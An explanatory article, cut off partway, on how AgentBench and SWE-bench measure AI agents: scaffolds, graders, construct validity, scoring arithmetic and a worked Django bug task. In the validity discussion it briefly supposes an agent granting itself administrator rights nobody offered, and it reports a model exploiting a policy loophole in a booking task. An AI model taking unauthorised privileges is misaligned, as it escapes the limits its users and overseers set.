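# How AgentBench, SWE-bench and AgentClinic measure the capability of AI agents, and what they leave out

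## What is an agent benchmark, and what is it supposed to measure?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with software to run and grade them, that researchers use to measure how well AI agents complete tasks. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several turns by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. The environment is the system the agent acts on, such as a computer terminal, a code repository or a simulated clinic. AgentBench, an early and broad example, has tasks in eight environments, including a Linux command line and a card game. In SWE-bench, the agent must repair code from real software projects, and in AgentClinic it must diagnose simulated patients.

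Benchmarks like these summarize a great deal of activity in a few numbers, chiefly the share of tasks that the agent solved. Readers then take these numbers as evidence of an ability, such as fixing bugs or evaluating a patient. That inference depends on several assumptions, and most disputes about agent benchmarks concern one of them.

### An exam question and an agent task

Older tests of language models mostly resemble exams. A multiple-choice question about Linux might list four commands, and the model has to pick the one that removes write permission from every file in a directory. A simple program scores the answer by comparing it with the key, so the model can get the mark without changing any files.

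*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead connects the model to a working Linux terminal and tells it, for example, to make all the files in the directory read-only, including those in subdirectories, except the user's own. One line of shell code can do this, but to write it safely the agent must first find out who owns which files and who "the user" is. Linux lets only a file's owner or an administrator change its permissions, so the agent needs administrator's rights to change other people's files. If it is logged in as the administrator, as is common inside a test container, the usual command for finding one's account name prints "root", which may not be the account of the person who made the request. An agent that misses this can make the user's own files read-only by mistake.

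An agent still needs the knowledge that an exam question tests, but that knowledge is not enough, because the agent's mistakes have consequences that it must notice and undo. That difference is much of the appeal of agent benchmarks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes a complaint about exams by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

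The added realism makes the test harder to build. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*: the benchmark's builders must set up a whole environment with tools, and the agent produces text, code or altered files instead of a multiple-choice answer. For a similar reason, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document, because they raise further questions about the agent's reliability, the software around the model and the configuration of the test system.

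### The parts of an evaluation

A task consists of an instruction, a starting situation and a criterion for success. In AgentBench's terminal tasks, the starting situation is a Docker container, which is an isolated and disposable Linux system. Scripts can create users and files in the container before the agent starts.

A language model only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, and turns the text into action. AgentBench's scaffold is simple. It prompts the model to write down a thought and then choose exactly one of three actions: run shell code, declare the task finished, or answer a question. The scaffold runs any code in the container, adds the output to the conversation (cutting it off if it is too long) and calls the model again. Once the conversation passes roughly 3,500 tokens (the small units into which models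 split text), the scaffold keeps the opening instruction, drops the oldest exchanges after it and inserts a note that messages are missing.

These choices affect the score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold (which Anthropic calls an "agent harness") together. Careful comparisons therefore name both. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 67 on an index of coding tasks using OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70 using Anthropic's Claude Code. Because the scaffolds differed as well as the models, these two scores don't show how much of the three-point gap is due to the models.

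An agent can keep working almost indefinitely, so benchmarks also limit the number of rounds. AgentBench's terminal tasks allow eight by default. An agent that would have finished in the ninth round gets the same failing result as one that deleted the directory in the first. The limit keeps costs down, but it also means that the benchmark rewards both competence and finishing in few rounds, whether or not its builders intended that.

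The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and observations on one task. In a good trajectory for the read-only task, the agent might list the files with their owners, identify the user's account, change the permissions, list the files again to check, and declare the task finished. The trajectory is distinct from the state the agent leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the booking exists only if it is in the airline's database.

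Deciding between success and failure is the job of the grader. In AgentBench's terminal environment the grader is a chain of small scripts, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. Each script receives the agent's answer, *o*₀, and the outputs of all the scripts before it:

*o*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*o*₀, *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ₋₁)

The agent passes only if every script exits with code 0, the Unix convention for "no error". A sensible chain for the read-only task would check every file in the directory to confirm that other people's files have lost their write permission and the user's files still have their original permissions.

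Other benchmarks use human experts or an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the result and gives a verdict. Anthropic describes graders written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but prone to rejecting valid solutions that don't match the expected pattern. LLM judges handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human verdicts, which are slow and expensive to get.

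The success rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved. AgentBench has 144 terminal tasks in its test set, so an agent that passes 72 of them has a success rate of 50%.

### The formal definition

Liu and colleagues describe agent evaluation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step with incomplete information. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. They write the process as a list of six elements, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *U*, *O*).

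| Element | Meaning | In the read-only task |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, states | The conditions the environment can be in | Every possible arrangement of files, owners, permissions and running programs in the container |
| *A*, actions | What the agent can do | Any valid shell command, or declaring the task finished |
| *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, transitions | How an action turns one state into the next | What Linux does with the command, such as removing write permission from a file |
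| *R*, rewards | How the process assigns a score | The grader's verdict: 1 if every check passes, 0 if any fails |
| *U*, instructions | What the agent has to achieve | The request, in plain English |
| *O*, observations | What the agent gets to see | The text that the terminal prints |

The biggest difference between an agent benchmark and an exam is partial observability, meaning that the agent sees only part of the environment's state. For example, two directories can contain the same file names but have files with different owners, and the right command depends on who owns them. Some actions are therefore worth taking only for the information they provide. A multiple-choice question can be described in the same terms, as the simplest case, with one observation, one action and then the reward.

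AgentBench's definition is looser than a textbook's, which would add a rule for which observations follow from which states and would usually let one action lead to several next states with different probabilities. AgentBench's definition gives each action exactly one result. That is a fair approximation for shell commands in a fresh container, but it fits less well when another language model writes a simulated patient's replies and may phrase them differently each time.

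The definition does not require the reward *R* to agree with the instruction *U*. People write the instruction in English and the reward in code, and the mathematics takes both as given. Whether the code rewards following the instruction depends on how well the benchmark is built.

### From a score to an ability

Suppose an agent passes the read-only task. To reach a useful conclusion, we have to infer from the grader's verdict that the agent did the task, from its doing the task that it has some ability, and from its having that ability in the test that it will be useful elsewhere. Psychologists have long worried about such inferences, because they too test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Their general term is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, describes as whether a test measures the phenomenon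 it is meant to measure. For agents, it helps to split construct validity into three kinds, one for each inference.

A benchmark has outcome validity when its grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. If a grader checks only whether other people's files are read-only, an agent that ignores the exception and makes every file in the directory read-only will pass. A grader can also fail an agent that did the task. For example, it might accept only the permission setting that lets everyone read a file and no one write to it or run it. An agent that removed write permission from a program but left it runnable would then fail, even though the file is now read-only.

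Real graders make the second kind of mistake too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. Whether that should count as success is debatable, because "really did the task" may mean more than one thing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action it took. An agent that locked the correct files by giving itself administrator rights that nobody had offered would do well on the first and badly on the second. A single pass-or-fail grade combines all three with some weighting, which the benchmark's users usually don't notice.

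Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. This term and the previous one come from Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark builders. As an invented example of a failure, suppose that the setup script gives every file in the directory to other users and none to the person asking. Locking everything is then the correct solution, and a flawless grader passes it. But an agent that overlooked the exception would also pass, so the result doesn't show whether the agent can follow one. The opposite failure is a task that no agent could do, for instance because the container doesn't grant the administrator's rights that the change requires.

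Most of the worry has been about the "only if" half. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls a closely related requirement "protocol validity": the whole evaluation procedure must leave no way to succeed without the ability. The full "if and only if" is an ideal, because capable agents sometimes make mistakes and weak ones sometimes get lucky. This is one reason to use many tasks. The definition also can't be applied until someone states which ability is being tested. For example, the directory with none of the user's own files is a poor test of following exceptions but a good test of changing permissions in bulk. Critics can check much less when a benchmark's stated target is as broad as "reasoning" or "decision-making".

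A benchmark has external validity when its score predicts performance outside the benchmark. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) requires evaluations calibrated well enough that their results can serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside the test environment. It lists several ways to show this, including documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For example, an agent might pass every file-permission task in fresh containers, each holding a dozen files and no running programs. A company then lets it tidy a shared server and asks it to make every file that doesn't belong to the user read-only. The agent does so, but a payment system writes to one of those files every few seconds, and the payments stop. The graders and the tasks may have been faultless, but the containers held nothing that a permission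 change could break.

An inspector can find bad graders and bad tasks by reading the benchmark's code and its trajectories, but external validity requires outside evidence. Measurement specialists look for a correlation between the score and some outside criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) identifies predictive validity, or how well the score predicts performance in real use, as the kind that matters for deployment. Because this is aQuestion of correlation, the three inferences depend on one another less than they first appear to. A benchmark with a sloppy grader could still rank agents in order of usefulness if its errors affected them all about equally, which would make it a decent guide to which agent to choose even though its scores would be a poor measure of how much any one agent can do.

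### Who relies on the scores

Model developers feature agent benchmarks prominently in their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 includes results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. The new model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Researchers also pool such results to track progress across the field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, combines many benchmarks into one index for the research group Epoch AI. On this index, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so which model ranks higher depends on the choice of tasks.

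Buyers, including governments, also use the scores. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, agreed to help the federal government's procurement agency evaluate AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The center's work includes selecting and interpreting benchmarks, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

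Evaluations also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, has separate sections on the evaluations the company used to assess "High" or "Critical" capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When a benchmark is used to judge a product, the worse error is a grader that passes failed work, because it misleads buyers about how good the product is. When the ability being tested is dangerous, the worse error is a broken task or a clumsy scaffold that makes a capable model look harmless.

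## How does AgentBench turn eight environments into one score?

AgentBench gives each model a single overall score. In the 2024 version of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 has the highest, 4.01, and the best open model, Meta's CodeLlama-34B, has 0.96. These scores are weighted combinations of results, not percentages. They cover 1,014 tasks in eight environments, measured with six metrics, and the weights reflect how badly language models did in 2023.

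### The eight environments

Liu and colleagues list the first five environments below as newly created. They adapted the other three from the published datasets ALFWorld, WebShop and Mind2Web.

| Environment | Example of a task | What the score measures | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system (new) | Count the non-empty directories inside /etc | Share of tasks solved | 144 |
| Database (new) | Mark every student with more than 60 points as "PASS" | Share of tasks solved | 300 |
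| Knowledge graph (new) | Name the instruments that Minnesota-born Nobel Prize winners play | Overlap with the correct answers (F1) | 150 |
| Card game (new) | Beat a simple program in a battle between teams of fish | A mix of wins and damage done | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles (new) | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Share of the plot's key points found | 50 |
| Household | Put a clean bar of soap on the countertop | Share of tasks solved | 50 |
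| Web shopping | Buy a redwood-coloured queen-size bedspread set for under $70 | How well the purchase fits the request | 200 |
| Web browsing | Find a recent post with over 10,000 upvotes and upvote it | Share of single steps that are right | 100 |

The environments described as new reuse some older material. The database questions come from five older datasets and the knowledge-graph questions from three. Even the operating-system tasks are only partly original. People wrote or collected about half of them, starting from problems on the programming site Stack Overflow and spending around two hours on each. GPT-4, which was also one of the models tested, generated most of the rest, and Liu and colleagues kept only the generated tasks whose sample solutions passed the grader.

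In the database environment, the agent writes SQL commands and a real MySQL server runs them. If the task is a question, the agent's answer must match the stored one exactly, apart from the order of the items. If the task is to insert or update rows, the grader computes a hash (a short code derived from the contents) of the final table and compares it with the hash of the correct table.

The knowledge graph is Freebase, which holds about three billion facts about 45 million people, places and things. No model could read it all, so the agent explores it with seven tools. For example, one tool lists an entity's relations, and another returns the items two sets share. Every question needs at least five tool calls, and the agent may make at most 15. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that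 the agent found). If a question has four correct answers and the agent names only two of them, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%.

In the card game, Aquawar, each side has four fish with different skills and hidden identities, and the side with more fish alive at the end wins. The score is 0.7 × the win rate + 0.3 × the damage rate, which is the damage the agent inflicted relative to total health. An agent that fails five times to produce a legal move loses immediately.

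GPT-3.5 hosts the puzzles: it is given the solution and answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". It also acts as an LLM judge. In one puzzle, some people count the stairs of an abandoned building at night and come back the next day to find that it has no stairs. GPT-3.5 breaks the solution to this puzzle into five key points and decides which of them the agent's questions have uncovered. Liu and colleagues report that this system matches human judges on the main measure, the share of key points found, but is more lenient on two secondary measures, especially towards open models.

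The household environment is a text simulation in which the agent moves between cabinets, sinks and countertops by choosing from a list of allowed actions. Web shopping uses a copy of an online store with about a million products from Amazon, and it gives partial credit:

reward = (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1) × *r*

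The factor *r* is 1 for the right type of product and drops to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 as the product's title differs more from the target's. If a request has two attributes, two options and a price limit, an agent that gets everything right except one option scores 4/5, or 0.8.

In web browsing, the agent answers multiple-choice questions about stored web pages, whereas the benchmark's other tasks are interactive. At each step, the agent sees a snapshot of a page and a record of the steps so far, then chooses among the ten most promising page elements, which a small language model has already picked out. The grader marks each step separately. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of the full tasks. GPT-4's 29.0 in web browsing is therefore the percentage of steps it got right, while its 78.0 in the household environment is the percentage of tasks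 it finished.

### The test conditions

AgentBench tested every model the same way. The prompt asked for a written thought before the action, as in the terminal tasks (chain-of-thought prompting), and usually included one worked example. Liu and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, with no self-criticism or search through alternative plans, on the grounds that most people deploy agents in this cheap and simple way. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next token. The limit of about 3,500 tokens on conversation history applied in all eight environments.

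These conditions made the comparison fair and affordable, but the scores are for models with a minimal scaffold and a short memory. The memory limit probably mattered less than it seems, at least for tasks that ended normally, since half of those took six rounds or fewer and half used no more than 1,850 tokens. The single run is a more lasting limitation, because it doesn't show how much a score would change on a second try.

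### The arithmetic behind 4.01

Liu and colleagues rejected a plain average of the eight scores because models did so much better in web shopping than elsewhere that it would have overshadowed the harder environments. They first divided each score by the average that 27 models had achieved in the same environment:

overall score = ⅛ × (*s*₁/*m*₁ + *s*₂/*m*₂ + … + *s*₈/*m*₈)

Here *s* is the model's score in an environment and *m* is the 27 models' average score in that environment. A model that was average in every environment would score 1. AgentBench keeps the averages fixed for later models, so new results remain comparable with old ones.

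| Environment | Average of the first 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ÷ average | What a perfect 100 would add to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 1.16 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 0.96 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 0.90 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 1.04 |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 3.57 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 0.96 |
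| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 0.41 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 1.08 |

GPT-4's eight ratios add up to 32.06, and an eighth of that is 4.01. The highest possible score is about 10.1.

A side effect of the formula, shown in the last column, is that a point is worth more in environments where the first 27 models did worse. One point on the puzzles adds 0.036 to the overall score, almost nine times the 0.004 that a point in web shopping adds. An agent that solved every puzzle and failed everything else would score about 3.6, which is higher than the 3.11 that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored with respectable results in all eight environments.

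This mattered less in 2023 than it might have, since no model scored above 16.6 on the puzzles, but the weights already affected some comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Instant ranks eighth of the ten commercial models, with 1.60, because it scored 12.6 on the puzzles. In a plain average of the eight scores it would come last, at 19.7, just behind two older models from OpenAI and Google.

One of the paper's conclusions is also sensitive to the weights. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B start from the same base model, but Vicuna's developers trained it further on conversations between users and ChatGPT. Vicuna has the higher overall score, 0.93 to 0.77, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such high-quality training data makes better agents. If we leave out the puzzles and average the other seven ratios, Llama 2 has the higher average, 0.88 to 0.74. The overall scores alone are therefore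 weak evidence for the conclusion. It could still be right, since Vicuna does better in five of the eight environments and much of Llama 2's score comes from the card game.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first version of the paper, in August 2023, covered 27 models. Liu and colleagues later added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which had paid for the study's computing. Their main finding was a wide gap between commercial and open models. The original eight commercial models averaged 2.15, and the 19 open ones averaged 0.51. Including the two later models raises the commercial average to 2.32. Every open model scored below the weakest commercial one, which scored 1.25, but the study included no open model with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

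GPT-4 came first in six of the eight environments. Claude 3 Opus came first in the database environment, and GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, came first in web shopping. Despite GPT-4's lead, Liu and colleagues judged that it was not yet a practically usable agent.

Larger open models did not reliably score higher. Llama 2 scored 0.78 with 70 billion parameters and 0.77 with 13 billion, and a rerun gave the same result. Extra training on code had mixed effects. At 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama scored higher than Llama 2 in web shopping (43.8 against 25.3) but lower in the card game (0.0 against 26.4). Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with fixed procedures, such as search, click and buy, but somewhat weakens strategic thinking. However, CodeLlama probably scored zero because it never made a legal move, since even a player choosing moves at random would do some damage.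 Thirteen of the 19 open models scored 0.3 or less in this game.

### Reasoning, or obeying a format?

Liu and colleagues recorded how each run ended, and their table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each way, averaged over the models. "Ended normally" covers wrong answers as well as right ones. An "invalid format" is a reply that the scaffold couldn't parse, and an "invalid action" is one that it could parse but the environment didn't allow.

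| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Hit the task limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
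| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

(The small remainders are runs in which the conversation became too long for the model.)

In the database environment, more than half of the runs ended because the model did not reply in the required format, a line reading "Action: Operation" followed by a single SQL command in a code block. These runs are little evidence of whether the model knew the right SQL. The average success rate was 13%, but it must have been roughly 28% among the runs that kept to the format.

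Strong models had this problem too. GPT-4 scored 32.0 in the database environment and GPT-3.5 scored 36.7, probably not because GPT-3.5 understands databases better. Its whole advantage comes from tasks that update existing rows, where it succeeded 66% of the time and GPT-4 only 32%. When Liu and colleagues had Claude 2 rewrite a small batch of these tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose to 66% and GPT-3.5's to 92%. They conclude that the original wording, which came from GPT-3.5, introduced no substantial bias, because GPT-3.5 still ranked above GPT-4. But new wording doubled GPT-4's success rate, so the score depends on more than skill with SQL. In the paper's own example of GPT-4 breaking the format, which is also an update task, the model explained how an UPDATE command works but didn't issue one.

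In the household environment, almost two thirds of the runs ended in an invalid action. Liu and colleagues compare two attempts at putting a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-4 searched the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, gave up too early, and then found the soap on the countertop, washed it and put it back. GPT-3.5 opened and closed the first cabinet over and over. They attribute this to GPT-3.5 losing track of its plan, and it did fail to adapt. But GPT-3.5 had tried several times to examine cabinet 2, and each time the environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. The scaffold replaces badly formed output with the most similar allowed action, which may have happened here. If so, GPT-3.5 was reasoning from the results of actions it hadn't chosen.

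Other failures look more like a lack of ability. In the operating system environment, 75% of runs ended normally but only about 11% succeeded, so most of the failures there were wrong answers. The most common cause of failure overall was reaching the limit on rounds, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. In more than 90% of these runs, the model had given two nearly identical replies within its last ten rounds. Such repetition is a real defect in an agent, but temperature 0 may have made it worse, because a model that always picks the most likely token will rarely escape a loop.

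The same records allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between commercial and open models came from format errors. Commercial models finished 61.5% of their runs normally and open models 39.1%, a difference of about 22 points. Invalid formats and actions account for 13 of these points, and task limits for another 12. Commercial models ran out of room for the conversation more often, which narrowed the gap by 3 points. By this count, following instructions about form mattered at least as much as whatever caused the endless loops.

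Obeying a format is arguably part of the job. A program can't carry out a command that it can't find in the text, so a company that deployed one of these models in 2023 would have run into the same failures. This is a good reason to use AgentBench to forecast how those models would behave in a similar scaffold, but a weaker reason to treat it as a measure of "reasoning and decision-making", the abilities that Liu and colleagues set out to assess.

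### Later versions and reruns

Leaving out one environment can change which model has the higher overall score. *ChatGLM* (2024), Zhipu's report on its GLM-4 models, gives AgentBench scores for seven environments, leaving out the card game as too time-consuming. GLM-4 leads GPT-4 on these seven by 3.79 to 3.69. The card game was GPT-4's best environment relative to the average. If we put it back, using the 34.1 that GLM-4 had scored in AgentBench's own tests, GPT-4 leads by 4.01 to about 3.68.

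Claude 3 Opus scores differently in the two papers. Its knowledge-graph score is 34.6 in one and 53.4 in the other, while its puzzle score rises from 14.3 to 20.0. Its overall score over the same seven environments rises from 3.03 to 3.62. The puzzle gain of less than six points contributes more to that rise than the knowledge-graph gain of almost 19 points.

AgentBench's developers then extended it in two directions, starting with images. *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models in five environments that require visual input: a simulated home, Minecraft, an Android phone, a set of websites and a web-design task. GPT-4o did best, solving 36.2% of the tasks. The benchmark also included 4,482 example trajectories for training, and most of the open models trained on them outperformed some of the weaker commercial models.

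The second change dealt with the format problem. In October 2025, the developers released AgentBench FC (short for "function calling"), which is now the main version. The model requests an action through a structured call to a named tool, so the scaffold no longer has to search for a command in free text. This version keeps the operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping environments, and drops the puzzles, the card game and web browsing. Its overall score is a plain average of five percentages, so it isn't comparable with the old score of 4.01.

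Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the first results in *AgentRL*. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 58.2% in its "thinking" mode, and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 52.2%. Much smaller models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family scored higher after the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model attempt tasks many times and rewarding its successes. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, reached 60.0%, and the largest, with 32 billion, reached 70.4%.

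The Qwen models had trained on the same kinds of tasks in the same five environments, while GPT-5 and Claude had only a prompt, so the results don't show that a 3-billion-parameter model was a better agent than GPT-5. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average from 37.2% to 70.4%, but raised its score on a separate test of function calling only from 59.9% to 61.4%. The skills also transferred poorly between environments. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on web shopping solved none of the household tasks, although it had solved 8.7% of them before the training. Much of what these models learned was evidently how to handle a particular environment.

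The untrained models' scores are also odd. GPT-5 solved 34.5% of the operating-system tasks and 65.4% of the household tasks, while GPT-4 solved 42.4% and 78.0% of the original versions in 2023. The tasks and prompts had changed, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to believe that GPT-5 was the weaker agent. The new interface removed one obstacle, but the scores still depend on things other than ability.

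Model developers now seem to prefer other agent benchmarks. Zhipu featured AgentBench in its GLM-4 report, but the agent tests in the evaluation notes for *GLM-5* (2026) include SWE-bench, Vending-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a command-line terminal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares models on Terminal-Bench and several relatives of SWE-bench, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds GAIA2, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and calendars. Of these benchmarks, Terminal-Bench is the most similar to AgentBench's operating-system tasks, but on a larger scale. One of GLM-5's set-ups gave the agent two hours per task and a memory of 128,000 tokens, while AgentBench allowed eight rounds and 3,500 tokens. The best model in the Beam comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

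Researchers now use AgentBench mainly as a source of ready-made environments for research on other questions. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) uses AgentBench's card game, operating system and database environments to study how assigning a role to an agent affects its performance. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a paper on making agents safer, uses 109 household tasks from the function-calling version to measure the agents' general ability.

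## How does SWE-bench test software engineering with real GitHub issues?

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems that the maintainers of 12 popular Python projects had already fixed, whereas AgentBench's developers wrote many of their tasks or had GPT-4 generate them. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs the tests that the programmers wrote for their own fix on the agent's code.

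### Repositories, issues, pull requests and tests

A repository holds a software project's files and a record of every change to them. Many projects keep theirs on the website GitHub, where anyone can read the code. Users can open an issue, a numbered entry with a title and a description, to report a problem, such as a crash when exporting an empty file, or to ask for a new feature.

A programmer who has a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. The project's maintainers review it, often ask for corrections, and merge it into the project if they are satisfied. A patch is a text file that records such a change by listing the lines to remove and the lines to add.

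A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and checks the result. A test of a function that adds numbers might call it with 2 and 3 and report a failure unless it returns 5. Programmers rerun a project's tests after each change to check that they haven't broken anything. When they fix a bug, they usually add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so that the bug can't come back unnoticed. SWE-bench depends on this habit because it uses those tests to check whether an AI agent has fixed the same bug.

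### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 projects from the 100 most downloaded Python packages in August 2023, including Django (for building websites), matplotlib (charts), scikit-learn (machine learning) and SymPy (algebra). The 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests in total.

A script kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates.

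For each candidate, the researchers then installed the project as it was before the pull request. They split the pull request into its changes to the tests and everything else, which is the human solution, called the gold patch. They added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. They kept a candidate only if it had at least one "fail-to-pass" test, meaning one that failed the first time and passed the second. They dropped candidates that would not install, and those whose tests call a function that the gold patch had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The remaining 2,294 candidates are about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

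This process is mostly automatic, so it is easy to repeat on newer pull requests. But nobody read each issue to check that it contained enough information to solve the problem. The tasks are also spread unevenly across projects. Django supplies 850 of them (37%) and Flask, another web framework, only 11, so a SWE-bench score depends heavily on how well an agent handles Django.

The median issue is 140 words long and concerns a project with almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The gold patch typically changes about 15 lines within a single function, so much of the work is finding which lines to change.

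### The grading rule

The agent sees the issue and the old code, but not the new tests, the gold patch or the pull request discussion. It submits a patch. The grader takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests.

A task counts as solved only if all its fail-to-pass tests and regression tests pass. Regression tests are those that passed both before and after the human fix, so if one fails, the agent has broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

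SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as an empty one. This mattered little in 2023, because most of the unsuccessful patches from the models Jimenez and colleagues tested didn't pass a single fail-to-pass test.

A strength of this rule is that it checks only what the code does, so a solution quite unlike the human one can pass. But a pass can be weak evidence that the agent has fixed the issue. In 60% of the tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks the fix. The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something tested elsewhere in the project and still pass.

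### One task from start to finish

The task django\_\_django-11099 takes its name from the project and the number of the pull request. Websites built with Django check a new username against a pattern of permitted characters. Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported on Django's issue tracker that this check was too lenient. The pattern was:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

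This is a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. The `^` marks the start of the text. The square brackets contain the permitted characters. Inside them, `\w` means any letter, digit or underscore, and the four symbols after it stand for themselves. The `+` after the brackets means "one or more of these", and the `$` marks the end of the text.

The check lets through one character that isn't permitted, a newline (the invisible character that the Enter key produces) at the end of a name. This happens because `$` in Python matches just before a final newline as well as at the very end of the text. The check therefore accepts "alice" followed by a newline, which looks the same as "alice" on most screens but is a different name to a computer. Grosse pointed out that `\Z` matches only at the very end, and suggested a corrected pattern.

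An agent working on this task gets Grosse's report and a copy of Django with several thousand files. The gold patch changes two lines in one of them, because Django has one check for unaccented letters and another for letters of any kind. Lines that start with a minus sign are the old code, and lines that start with a plus sign are the new code:

```
class ASCIIUsernameValidator
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
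+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'

class UnicodeUsernameValidator
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A hidden test for this fix would give both checks a username that ends in a newline and require them to reject it. In simplified form, with `\n` standing for the newline, it might look like this:

```
for validator in [ASCIIUsernameValidator(), UnicodeUsernameValidator()]:
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
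        validator("alice\n")
```

The test passes only if both checks raise an error. It fails on the old code, which accepts the name. Regression tests would confirm that the checks still accept "alice" and still reject "alice smith", which contains a space. They would catch a patch that rejects every username.

An agent that corrected only one of the two checks would fail. Grosse's exact suggestion would pass. His pattern also replaces the `^` with `\A`, but the two symbols behave identically here.

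This task is easy because Grosse's report names the module that contains the faulty code and supplies a working replacement, so the agent mainly has to put the new code in the right place. Passing shows that the agent can navigate a large project and make a precise edit, but gives little evidence of whether it could have diagnosed the bug.

### SWE-bench Verified

Other tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, in which a user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see.

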